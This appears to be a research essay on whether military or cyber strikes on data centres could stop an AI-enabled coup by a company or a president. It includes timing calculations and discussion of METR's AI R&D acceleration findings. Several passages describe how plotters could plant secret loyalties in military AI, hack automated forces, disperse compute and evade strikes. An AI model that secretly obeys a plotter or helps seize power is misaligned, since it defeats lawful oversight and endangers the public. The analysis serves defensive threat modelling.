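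The options run from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattack and bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes advises working out beforehand whether strikes would be feasible and what they would risk, though some headlines made it sound as if he wanted them to go ahead.

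A week after the report, Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Officials could then work backwards from the technology to the policy, as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) covered the proposal.

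Agreeing on a standard of proof beforehand would shorten response time, as other advance planning does. In September 2026, Stokes was recommending that agencies begin this work, which suggests that the United States had not yet settled on a standard.

A threshold for a strike will be hard to set. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor something outsiders can observe. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. That could leave more time to intervene after AGI arrives, but it also makes an early strike harder to justify, since the country might never gain that wealth and power.

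Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer a strike on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't decide Chinese policy, but any American president considering a strike would have to take the possibility of retaliation seriously, and so would a Chinese leader considering a strike on the United States.

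### Would a foreign government recognise a private plot?

All these arguments are about rival states. Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States and China as unified actors, and that this assumption fits China better because private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. The assumption fails when a small group tries to seize power, because the country is then divided.

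Foreign spies might be unable to tell a company-led coup from a company working for its government, because the chips and buildings would be the same. The two would differ in who could use the strongest model without supervision and whose orders it secretly followed, neither of which would show up in satellite images.

This confusion may not matter for MAIM. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would fear it whether a president or a chief executive was in charge. It might sabotage the project because of what the AI could do, and so stop a coup it did not suspect.

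The threat of a foreign strike would also have large gaps as a protection against coups. Davidson's imagined plotter diverts 1% of a company's compute, which hardly changes how the company looks from abroad. A foreign government that didn't know about the plot would stop it only if it thought the company's ordinary work was dangerous enough to attack. A group might need much less than superintelligence to take over one country, and could succeed before any rival felt threatened. Some foreign governments might welcome the coup if it kept a rival busy or brought a friendlier ruler to power.

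A foreign government that discovered the plot might do more good by exposing it than by launching a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so foreign spies might learn of a secret loyalty before the home government did. If they passed on evidence that investigators could check, the home government could order a shutdown or occupy the site. But Washington would be inclined, sometimes correctly, to dismiss a Chinese claim that an American chief executive was planning a coup as an attempt to cripple a competitor.

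Once a coup was under way, the foreign government would need to know much more about who was responsible. If AI systems in an American data centre attacked Chinese networks during the seizure, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the American government had ordered the attack or was losing a fight with the people who had. Their response would depend on whom they blamed, as in the RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues. If they guessed wrong, they could attack a government that was trying to stop the group responsible.

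### Can anyone deter a small group?

A state that gives up its AI project still has its territory and its army. What a plotter keeps by giving up depends on when he stops. Early on, a chief executive who drops the idea keeps his wealth and position, so even a moderate risk of failure might be enough to deter him. After he has planted hidden loyalties in military systems, stopping is less attractive because somebody may find them later, so going ahead could look safer.

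Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related problem about states. A country that halts its project loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protection, and that a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are less useful against a group inside a company, because the company could say that it was protecting its data centres from foreign missiles, and its government might help to pay.

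Delaney lists hardened data centres and training spread over many sites as sensible investments for people who want the United States to win the AI race. Both would make it harder for China to stop an American project. They could also make it harder for the American government to stop a company that had turned against it, particularly if the company controlled the sites' entrances and power supply.

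A foreign government also can't threaten a group it doesn't know exists, but it can tell the group's government that it will sabotage dangerous projects unless somebody supervises them. This is probably the most promising way to apply MAIM to small groups. A government that expected to suffer for what its companies did would have more reason to put inspectors inside them, and inspections meant to reassure a rival might reveal that a few executives had exclusive access to a model. But checking where chips are, or how many are training a new model, wouldn't show whom the finished model obeys.

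In an executive coup, even this indirect threat goes to the wrong person, because the head of government who receives it is the plotter. Delaney's third claim also becomes much less plausible. He expects Washington to back down partly because the government would still be democratically accountable enough to prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, but a president seizing power would be trying to escape that accountability. Delaney's 25% can't serve as an estimate of the chance of stopping a small group, because at least one of the claims behind it changes in every version of the coup.

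### Whose side would the home government take?

If a foreign state struck before anyone had exposed the plot, the home government would almost certainly treat the strike as an attack on the country, defend the company and perhaps retaliate. The company's leaders would become victims of foreign aggression and could ask for more protection and secrecy. A president planning an executive coup would gain an excellent excuse for emergency powers. So a strike could come early enough to damage the compute and still help the plotters, if they had enough left elsewhere.

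Covert sabotage carries less of this risk because the home government might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur. But sabotaging training would do little once the open phase had begun.

If a company openly moved against the government, officials would want to shut off its compute as quickly as possible. They could normally do this faster by cutting the power or sending troops than by waiting for a foreign air force. Foreign help would matter mainly if the company had disabled or taken control of those means. Someone would then have to ask for the strike, and the foreign leader would have to believe that this person still spoke for the government. The leader would also want to be sure that nobody would respond with nuclear weapons, which depends on who controls them by then. Allies who had planned for this might settle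 it all in a day or two, but rivals who had spent years preparing to sabotage each other probably wouldn't.

Foreign intervention is simplest when the group seizes power in one country and rents its compute in another. The country that hosts the data centre can order the operator to cut off the customer, without a military strike. But it has to know which customer to cut off, and care enough about a foreign coup to act before the new rulers find another supplier.

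## Arguments about who would command the forces able to strike

Stopping compute by force requires someone who commands suitable forces and is willing to use them. According to the capture argument, a successful seizure of power removes that threat, because whoever takes over the state also takes over its aircraft, missiles and police. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any political or military authority in a "snap coup".

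It is hard to dispute that a group would command the forces able to strike its data centres once it had taken power. But a group that relies on compute to take power has to keep its data centres running until it controls those forces, which could strike them in the meantime. A president already commands the forces, while the head of an AI company has to capture them, disable them or persuade them to stand aside.

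### When the plotter is commander-in-chief

In the United States, orders to bomb something normally come from the president or the defence secretary. Before September 2001, this applied even to shooting down an airliner, according to the official inquiry's text in History on the Net's *The 9/11 Commission*. Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001) reported that after the attacks some generals could give that order themselves, but only as a last resort when they had no time to consult their superiors. NORAD, the command that defends American and Canadian airspace, now also watches for threats from inside the United States.

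A government can authorise officers in advance to use force at home, which can cut decision time to minutes. But a diving airliner is much easier to recognise as a threat than a data centre that a president is using to overthrow the constitution. The generals' authority to shoot down airliners also came from the leaders above them. A president planning a coup wouldn't authorise anyone to bomb the compute behind it, and could cancel any such authority that a predecessor had granted.

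Congress can impeach a president and courts can declare orders illegal, but neither commands the forces able to strike. The quickest legal way to change who gives the orders is probably the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to do the job, which makes the vice president acting president at once. If the president contests this, Congress can take up to three weeks to settle it, and in the meantime every general has to decide whose orders count. A president planning a coup will also have chosen a cabinet unlikely to make that declaration.

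American courts have limited a president's use of troops at home, but they have acted slowly. According to Penn CERL's *Federal Troop Deployments to Quell Civil Unrest* (2025), Donald Trump sent roughly 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles in 2025, and California sued immediately. The trial ended on 13 August, about two months after the troops arrived. According to JURIST's *Does Trump Have ‘Unquestioned Power’ to Deploy Troops to US Cities* (2025), the judge found that the Guard had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for law enforcement.

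That December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the ruling left open the president's powers under the Insurrection Act, according to Cobb County Courier's *The Insurrection Act is one of at least 26 legal loopholes*. That act lets a president send troops to suppress a rebellion without the state's request, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act*. Hodge and Ghaith (2026) argue that using it against protesters is largely unprecedented and unlawful. A court might well agree, but a ruling that took two months would come too late to stop a three-day coup.

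### Refusing an order and giving one

The more familiar protection is that soldiers can refuse orders. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel are so opposed to breaking the law that a president would get little active help from them in a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, describes this ability to refuse as an important check on governments that automation is likely to weaken.

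But most officers would find it much harder to attack the compute behind a coup than to refuse to take part in it. A battalion that stays in its barracks protects the protesters but leaves the data centres running. To stop the data centres, an officer would have to attack a site in his own country, without orders and against the president's wishes. And if AI is running the ministries and flying the drones, the president may be content for the human soldiers to do nothing.

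Automating the military could remove the chance that soldiers refuse orders. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but its drafters did not have robot armies in mind. Reading it line by line, he can't be confident that it forbids a robot army that simply obeys the commander-in-chief. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that American courts tend to go by the text of a law more than by what its drafters intended. Officers who might have struck the data centres would then face an army that was at least arguably lawful.

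### When the forces start out hostile

These laws work from the start against leaders of an AI company who try to seize power. A president can use the Insurrection Act against them, though according to JURIST he must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. Issuing it takes little time, but it also warns the company that he is about to use troops.

Bombing a site is harder to justify legally than occupying it. Yoo and Delahunty (2001), in *Authority for Use of Military Force To Combat Terrorist Activities*, advised the White House that the president could use the military against terrorists inside the country. They reasoned that the Posse Comitatus Act covers law enforcement but not military operations, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary. In 2008 their former office, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, urged caution before relying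 on the opinion "in any respect" (*October 23, 2001 OLC Opinion Addressing the Domestic Use of Military Force*). The Defense Department has occasionally suggested that the Constitution itself allows such action for "homeland defense", according to Brookings' *How can the president put soldiers on the streets of Los Angeles*.

A cyberattack might stop the compute without destroying anything. In *Coming Soon?*, Healey and Rosenzweig (2025) see few legal obstacles to a president ordering one on domestic networks. They meant this as a warning about presidents, but the same freedom would help a president defend the government against a company. Overall, arguments with lawyers would probably delay a determined president by hours rather than weeks.

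So the company has to deal with the forces themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated military can give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas other kinds of attack only disable them. But disabling them is enough to protect the company's compute for a while, since an aircraft that won't start can't bomb a data centre, and this requires a much less successful cyberattack than taking command of an air force.

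If the company also supplies the military's AI, it might not need to hack anything. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how a supplier without command authority can gain leverage by suspending, narrowing or delaying access to a model the military relies on. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company could acquire this sort of power unintentionally because the government came to depend on it for critical operations. But armed forces were able to bomb buildings long before they had AI models. Cutting off the planning software would slow a strike while officers worked out how to do it by hand, and would also show them which company to target.

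### A loyal tenth

Filan suggested to Davidson that a plotter would need nearly all the military's AI systems to share the same loyalty. Davidson disagreed, saying it would be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal if the other 90% would "defer to inaction" in a chaotic constitutional crisis. The loyal 10% would seize power, nothing would stop them, and everyone else would face a takeover that had already happened.

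Davidson was adapting Singh's argument about human soldiers, but he accepts that if two thirds of an army know that they all support the government, the remaining third can't win. This weakens the argument when applied to machines. AI systems that nobody had tampered with might exchange messages and establish within seconds that they were the majority, unless the plotter had cut their communications. If they did nothing, it would have to be because of sabotage or the way they were built.

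Military robots could easily fail to stop a coup because of how they were built. A careful engineer might want them to take no side when the president and Congress each claim to be in charge. That rule would stop the robots from storming Congress on the president's orders, but if a disloyal tenth of them stormed it anyway, the other nine tenths would not intervene. Forethought recommends AI that follows the law but admits that nobody knows quite what such a system should do when the authorities disagree about what the law is.

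The claim also assumes that the loyal tenth is automated enough to operate without human crews who might object, and that any people in the other nine tenths would hesitate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the military need not be fully automated, since a handful of battalions has often been enough to take a capital.

The plotter would also need a way to control a tenth of the force. If one company's AI designed the whole force, a single hidden loyalty could spread to all of it. Forethought therefore wants militaries to use several independent suppliers. But if ten suppliers each provided a tenth, corrupting one of them would still be enough. Having several suppliers helps mainly by leaving the other nine tenths free to resist, but that helps little if their designers told them to wait.

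Separate chains of command similarly make it harder for a plotter to prevent a strike. A plotter can paralyse every unit by capturing one headquarters if they all wait for its orders, but has to stop the navy, the air force and the regional commands separately if each can act alone.

Even if a loyal tenth of the forces is enough to take the capital, it may not be enough to protect the compute. A strike needs only a few aircraft, so almost every unit within reach of the data centres has to hold back. Suppose there are 50 such units and each has an independent 5% chance of acting. The chance that none of them acts is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If all 50 run the same software and receive the same instructions, they will act together or not at all, and the chance that none acts is 95%. These numbers are illustrative, but a group worried about its data centres should probably care less about how many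 units are loyal than about whether the rest would all make the same decision.

Several precautions would make the plan much harder to carry out. Davidson suggests using one independently developed AI to audit another, because a plotter is unlikely to have corrupted both. He also thinks that well-designed AI soldiers could resist coups more reliably than people do. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials, possibly with a judicial veto, so that no one person can direct enough weapons to seize power.

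That last proposal would also slow down a legitimate strike, and a plotter who had won over one of the officials might be able to block the strike. One solution would be to require many approvals for an attack on people but very few for disconnecting a data centre from the grid, since a mistaken disconnection is easy to reverse.

### People the group hasn't captured

A group would probably capture some of the country's forces quickly and others slowly or not at all. Old aircraft with human crews are hard to take over by hacking, and their pilots may not believe the new government's broadcasts. Davidson points out that human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, and Wiblin adds that leaders don't know in advance whether their troops will do it. A leader unsure of their troops might hesitate to send them to guard a data centre against a crowd.

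Even obedient troops may not do what their leaders intended. During the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the president invoked the Insurrection Act, but the commander there seems to have misunderstood how it worked. According to the Cobb County Courier, he forbade his troops to support the police directly. Troops would probably depart from their leaders' intentions more often under new rulers whose orders were of doubtful legality.

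Regional governments have their own police, and American governors command their states' National Guards until the president takes them over. A governor could send officers to occupy a data centre without asking the national government. This would work best if a company were trying to seize power, because a president trying to do so could take control of the Guard first, or place federal troops around the building before the governor understood what was in it.

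The staff of the data centres and power companies may be the people who could stop the compute soonest, since they know where the switches are. But they would have to know what the machines were being used for, and the group seizing power could threaten them or lock them out fairly easily. A group that had automated maintenance and built its own power plant would no longer need most of them.

### Foreign and nuclear forces

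A group that takes over one country gets only that country's nuclear weapons, so foreign states could still strike its data centres, as proponents of MAIM expect states to strike a rival's. Davidson finds foreign intervention one of the less convincing reasons to expect a takeover to be undone, because outsiders rarely reverse coups even in weak countries without nuclear weapons. Wiblin agreed that fear of retaliation could greatly discourage foreign states once the group controlled the nuclear chain of command.

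The weapons themselves would very probably survive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained why in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut them off from their commanders or intercept whatever was launched. Submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and mobile launchers can move between concealed places on land. One submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would fail, and it couldn't test its plan beforehand.

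A domestic takeover changes none of this, but foreign nuclear weapons could not be relied on to undo the takeover. Winter-Levy describes nuclear weapons as a limit on what a state can force another nuclear power to accept, especially when the survival of that power's regime is at stake. New rulers who inherited an arsenal would have the same protection. Foreign nuclear forces might therefore stop the group from dominating the world but do very little to stop it from ruling at home.

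*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), by the blogger pimpale, defends in detail the contrary view that AI could make a disarming first strike possible. One of its arguments is that leaders could lose most of their land-based missiles before deciding how to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in under 10. Leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a response.

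These times depend very little on AI, as pimpale acknowledges. Submarines on patrol don't have to fire within 10 minutes, so the attacker would still have to find them or intercept their missiles. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24, far fewer than one submarine could carry. The hope is that AI would make weapons so cheap to develop and produce that a superpower could afford around 100,000 interceptors in space.

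In pimpale's view, only the United States or China could attempt this, and it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead in AI. That is far longer than a three-day coup. Rivals would also notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. Winter-Levy worries more about AI getting better at analysing intelligence a state already collects, because a rival might not realise that its hidden weapons had become easier to find. He accepts that very fast AI progress could open dangerous periods of vulnerability, but expects physics, testing and slow institutions to remain obstacles. A group seizing power would be unwise to count on a disarming strike to protect its data centres in the first weeks.

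### Loyal forces that hold back

A government that keeps control of its air force might still not bomb a data centre, because hospitals, banks, ministries and armed forces rent computing from the same few companies. The Diplomatic Insight's *AI Militarization, Data Centers, and the New Architecture of Risk* notes that Amazon provides cloud services, including classified ones, to the American and British defence ministries. The targeted data centre might run part of the system the military would use to plan the attack.

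The damage to other users depends on how the group has spread its work. A cluster that only trains models may have few other users, so bombing it would interrupt little else. But if the group uses a tenth of the capacity at each of 20 ordinary sites, destroying all 20 would remove two sites' worth of its compute and 18 sites' worth of everyone else's. A group expecting a strike would have good reason to spread its work this way, though the links between its machines would be slower.

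Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers ways to stop an AI in the extreme case that it has spread around the world, such as shutting down the internet or creating an electromagnetic pulse with a high-altitude explosion. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and all risked catastrophic collateral damage. A human group with a few large data centres would be a far easier target. But if the group spread copies of its AI more widely, a government would have to destroy more to stop them, and its leaders would probably hesitate longer.

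In a company-led coup, the company could itself threaten to shut down hospitals that depend on its data centers. This might backfire, because a government that expected to lose those services anyway would have less reason not to strike. A more careful group would keep every hospital and bank running, so that any deaths from a strike would look like the government's fault. The government could avoid this problem by occupying the data centers instead, if its troops could reach them.

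### When the window closes

In an executive coup, domestic forces may never have an opportunity to strike the compute. Stopping it could still change the outcome, but by the time anyone recognises the plot, their commanders already answer to the plotter. The best chance comes before the leader has automated the military, when officers can still follow an acting president or a governor can still send in the police.

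In a company-led coup, the window is more likely to close in stages. Legal orders and power cuts may be the first methods to fail. Police can occupy the building until armed drones guard it. Unless the company grounds them at the outset, aircraft may remain a threat the longest, because they don't have to get past the guards. The window can also reopen. If engineers regain control of one hacked squadron on the second day, a government that had no means of striking has one again.

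A foreign strike on the data centres can affect the outcome for as long as foreign forces can reach them and the group seizing power still needs them. Whether any foreign government would strike depends a good deal on whether the group has nuclear weapons. In a nuclear-armed country, a president seizing power would control the weapons from the start, while a company's leaders would have to take control of them and convince foreign governments that they had. In a country without nuclear weapons, the new rulers would have to worry about foreign air forces for much longer.

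## Calculations and simulations of the timing

No AI-enabled seizure of power has happened, so nobody has measured how long one takes. Simple arithmetic can show how the chance of a timely strike depends on the window of vulnerability, the response time and how fast the group seizing power captures the forces able to strike. All the inputs in the example below are assumptions.

### A worked example

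Suppose a government takes 20 days on average to stop the compute after the first recognisable sign of a seizure. Suppose also that the window averages five days if the group hides its preparations well, and 120 days if it leaves recognisable signs for months.

Actual times vary around these averages. The simplest assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, in which an event that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen on each new day, however long the wait has been. If the response time averages 20 days, a government still working on its response then has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing it on any given day.

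Three events now compete. The government completes its response, the window closes, or the group captures the forces. Call their average times r, w and c, and assume that the three times are independent. A strike comes in time if the response is complete at some moment t when the window is still open and the forces are still free. Adding up the chances over every possible t gives

> ∫₀^∞ (1/r) e^(−t/r) · e^(−t/w) · e^(−t/c) dt = (1/r) / (1/r + 1/w + 1/c).

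Each event's daily rate is one divided by its average time in days. The chance that the response comes first is the response's rate divided by the sum of the events' rates.

If the group never captures the forces, 1/c is zero, and the chance of a strike in time is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2), or 20%, for the five-day window and about 86% for the 120-day window. If the group captures the forces after 30 days on average, the chance drops to about 55% for the 120-day window. It drops only to 18% for the five-day window, because that window has usually closed before the group captures the forces.

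An exponential response time unrealistically lets a government notice, decide and strike within an hour. A more realistic version splits the 20-day average into a fixed three days that no government can avoid and a random part averaging 17 days. A window averaging five days has an e^(−3/5), or 55%, chance of still being open after the first three. If it is, the remaining window still averages five days, and the government strikes before it closes with probability (1/17)/(1/17 + 1/5), or 23%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the government about a 12% chance of striking in time.

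| Average window | No capture | Capture after 30 days on average | Three-day minimum response, no capture | Three-day minimum response and capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 120 days | 86% | 55% | 85% | 52% |

The three-day minimum cuts the government's chance almost in half when the window is short but barely changes it when the window is long. A seven-day minimum, about the delay RAND scripted in its exercise for identifying the attacker, would reduce the five-day figure to 7%.

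### Which assumptions matter most

Without capture or a minimum response time, the formula simplifies to w/(w + r), so only the ratio of the two averages matters. Halving the response time has the same effect as doubling the window, and either would raise the five-day figure from 20% to 33%. If AI made both the plotters and the government ten times faster, the chance wouldn't change. But a general speeding up would probably favour the plotters, because better models won't let a cabinet decide ten times faster whether to bomb a site in its own country.

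When the window is short, the chance of a strike in time depends heavily on the spread of response times. If the window is fixed at five days and the response time varies randomly, the chance is 22%. If the response time is fixed at 20 days and the window varies randomly, the chance is below 2%. Nearly all of the chance in the short case therefore comes from unusually fast government responses.

The average response time can therefore be misleading. A government that has planned for half of all possible plots might respond to those in two days and to the rest in 38. Its average would also be 20 days, but its chance of responding within a random window averaging five days would be about 34%, compared with 20% in the original example. Planning very thoroughly for some plots may do more good than responding a little faster to all of them.

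A second mistake is to put the average window into the formula. If the two kinds of seizure are equally likely, the government's chance is halfway between 20% and 86%, or 53%. The average window is 62.5 days, for which the formula gives 76%. The long windows raise the average a lot, but the government would probably win those cases even with a somewhat shorter window.

The assumption of independence is the hardest to defend. A plotter who learns of an investigation may act at once, closing the window just as the response is making progress. Carelessness by the plotters has the opposite effect, because it lengthens the window and also speeds up the government's response. On some routes, capturing the forces and closing the window are the same event. If the group wins by hacking the army, entering 1/w and 1/c separately counts the same danger twice.

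How much capture matters depends on who is seizing power. In an executive coup, the president commands the forces from the start, so c is zero and there is no chance of a strike ordered through the normal chain of command, however long the window is. In a company-led coup, c might be weeks, or the company might never achieve capture. If capture took only five days on average, a 120-day window would give the government a 19% chance of striking, slightly lower than its chance with a five-day window and no capture.

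Foreign forces would help somewhat, because capturing the home army doesn't stop them. Suppose a foreign government is also willing to strike and takes 60 days on average to do so, while the home forces are captured after 30 days, as before. The chance of a strike in time rises from 55% to about 82% for the 120-day window, but only from 18% to 23% for the five-day window. The assumption that the foreign government is willing to strike is probably the most generous one in the calculation.

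All these figures are chances that a strike arrives in time, not that it stops the group.

### How fast AI is improving

A group could shorten the window for striking its compute by building a large lead in AI before outsiders noticed. How quickly it could do that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and experts have disagreed about this for some time. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some people see AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report nevertheless calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. In some economic models, many years of progress happen within months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study.

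In 2025, Forethought estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that comes from better algorithms and data without additional chips. It gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of the uncertainty is about how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Successive doublings of software efficiency come faster and faster if each one speeds up research by more than enough to offset this, but otherwise progress slows again.

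Even an accelerating process can take a while to become fast. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 days and each one takes 20% less time than the one before. The fifteenth doubling is the first to take less than five days, and it begins about 478 days after the start. By then, people inside the company would have seen more than a year of steady acceleration. If the first doubling took ten days instead, they would have about 48 days before the fifteenth began.

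The best evidence on the actual pace of AI R&D is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

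The number rests mainly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

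METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence, as Lorica notes, involves tasks with clear answers, and planning a coup is not such a task.

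By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. However, according to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the new head of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times at the end of November that the company's models were improving themselves.

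These statements conflict less than they seem to. A company that automates half of its research still has to wait for the other half. Even if the automated half took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast, and any new work checking the AI's output would reduce that gain. Anthropic may also be further along. The two assessments were made differently, since Google judged itself and METR was an outside assessor. AI is probably already speeding up research considerably in at least one company, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

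Some people expect the pace to rise soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation could be right, but it assumes that the last tasks to be automated won't be much harder than the earlier ones. But informed people have recently guessed too low. The analyst Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

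### What outsiders could see of it

METR's assessment also has some bearing on when the window opens. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is hard to deny only when the internal models are included. A foreign government, or a home government without access to the company, would have only the public models to judge from.

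METR's readers learned less than METR did, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a good commercial reason, but a company with a bad reason for secrecy could also give it.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If a 120-day window had opened on 15 July, an outsider who relied on the published review would have had a week left.

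The comparison is unfair to METR, which was writing a careful assessment, not operating a warning system. A government with its own people inside the company might have formed a view in July. Still, outside readers of the review learned about a possible threshold nearly four months late, even though the company cooperated and the evaluator was competent.

Access to a company's research data also doesn't show how it uses its compute. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Nothing suggests the check would have revealed anything sinister, and it might well have been too coarse to catch a diversion of 1%, the amount Davidson's imagined plotter takes. But a government worried about secret plotting would want to know where the compute goes at least as much as how fast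 the models are improving.

### Why faster research need not mean a faster takeover

A company that doubles its research speed would need a year, not a week, to gain a decisive advantage, if it starts level with its rivals, they continue at the old pace, and the advantage requires a lead worth one year of progress at that pace. If the company works at s times their speed, it gains (s − 1) days of lead every day, so it needs 365/(s − 1) days.

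| Speed relative to rivals | Time to gain a one-year lead |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 3 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 41 days |
| 74 times | 5 days |

At METR's estimated speed-up for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, opening the lead would take between six months and more than three years. Those times are too short, because they assume that rivals stay at their old pace, and rivals are also using AI. In Forethought's more extreme case, ten years of progress in one, it would take about six weeks. The pace would vary, and the fastest weeks of an intelligence explosion might be several times faster than the average. Even so, opening the lead within five days would require progress far faster than anything METR observed.

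A company might build its lead over a year and then use it over a weekend. The speed of research determines how long the preparation phase lasts, but the open phase can be short or long at any research speed. Fast research endangers defenders mostly because it leaves them less time between the first sign and the coup.

The effect of faster research on the government's chance depends on what else the group has to do. In the earlier case of a 120-day window, a 20-day response and no capture, the government's chance is 86%. If the group spends half of that window on research and half on building things, buying equipment and getting people into position, and AI makes the research ten times faster, the window shrinks to 66 days and the chance falls to 77%. If the research took no time, the chance would still be 75%. But if the whole 120 days had been research, a tenfold speed-up would cut the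 window to 12 days and the chance to 38%.

Work in the physical world is likely to be the slower part. In its 2025 work on industrial growth, Forethought expected physical output to rise about tenfold within a few years if AI directed human workers. Fully automated factories using roughly today's physical technology might copy themselves about once a year. At that rate, an industry would grow by less than 1% in five days, and would need more than three years to have ten times as many factories.

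Forethought also considered much smaller machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. At one doubling a week, tenfold growth would take 23 days, so a secret build-out could be very quick. But a group would first have to invent those machines and get them working, presumably with slower equipment. Bostrom's fast takeoff is most worrying if an AI could skip that stage, and there is little evidence on whether it could, because the technology is so far from anything that exists.

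The route that depends least on factories is hacking a military that has already been automated. This requires software, which is what faster AI research produces most directly, so a sudden improvement might turn into usable power within days. The group would still need time to get into the right systems and find out whether the attack worked on the actual equipment, but a company that already supplied the software might have done much of this in the ordinary course of business. Faster research therefore shortens the window most when the state has already built the automated forces the group would take over.

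### Simulated strikes on compute

The other half of the problem is how much a strike would accomplish. A quantitative simulation from 2026 estimates how far attacks on compute would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence.

The model has four main inputs. The first is the target, which is the amount of effective compute needed to train a given future system, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute includes improvements in software, so if a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many operations, effective compute doubles. The second is a forecast of how fast the world's physical compute will grow, with estimates of how much each country has and how its clusters are distributed. China starts with about 14% of the world total, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the strike because the model assumes tighter controls on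 its supply of chips. The third is how much additional compute improves software. The fourth is the attack, which removes some of a country's compute. The delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the target.

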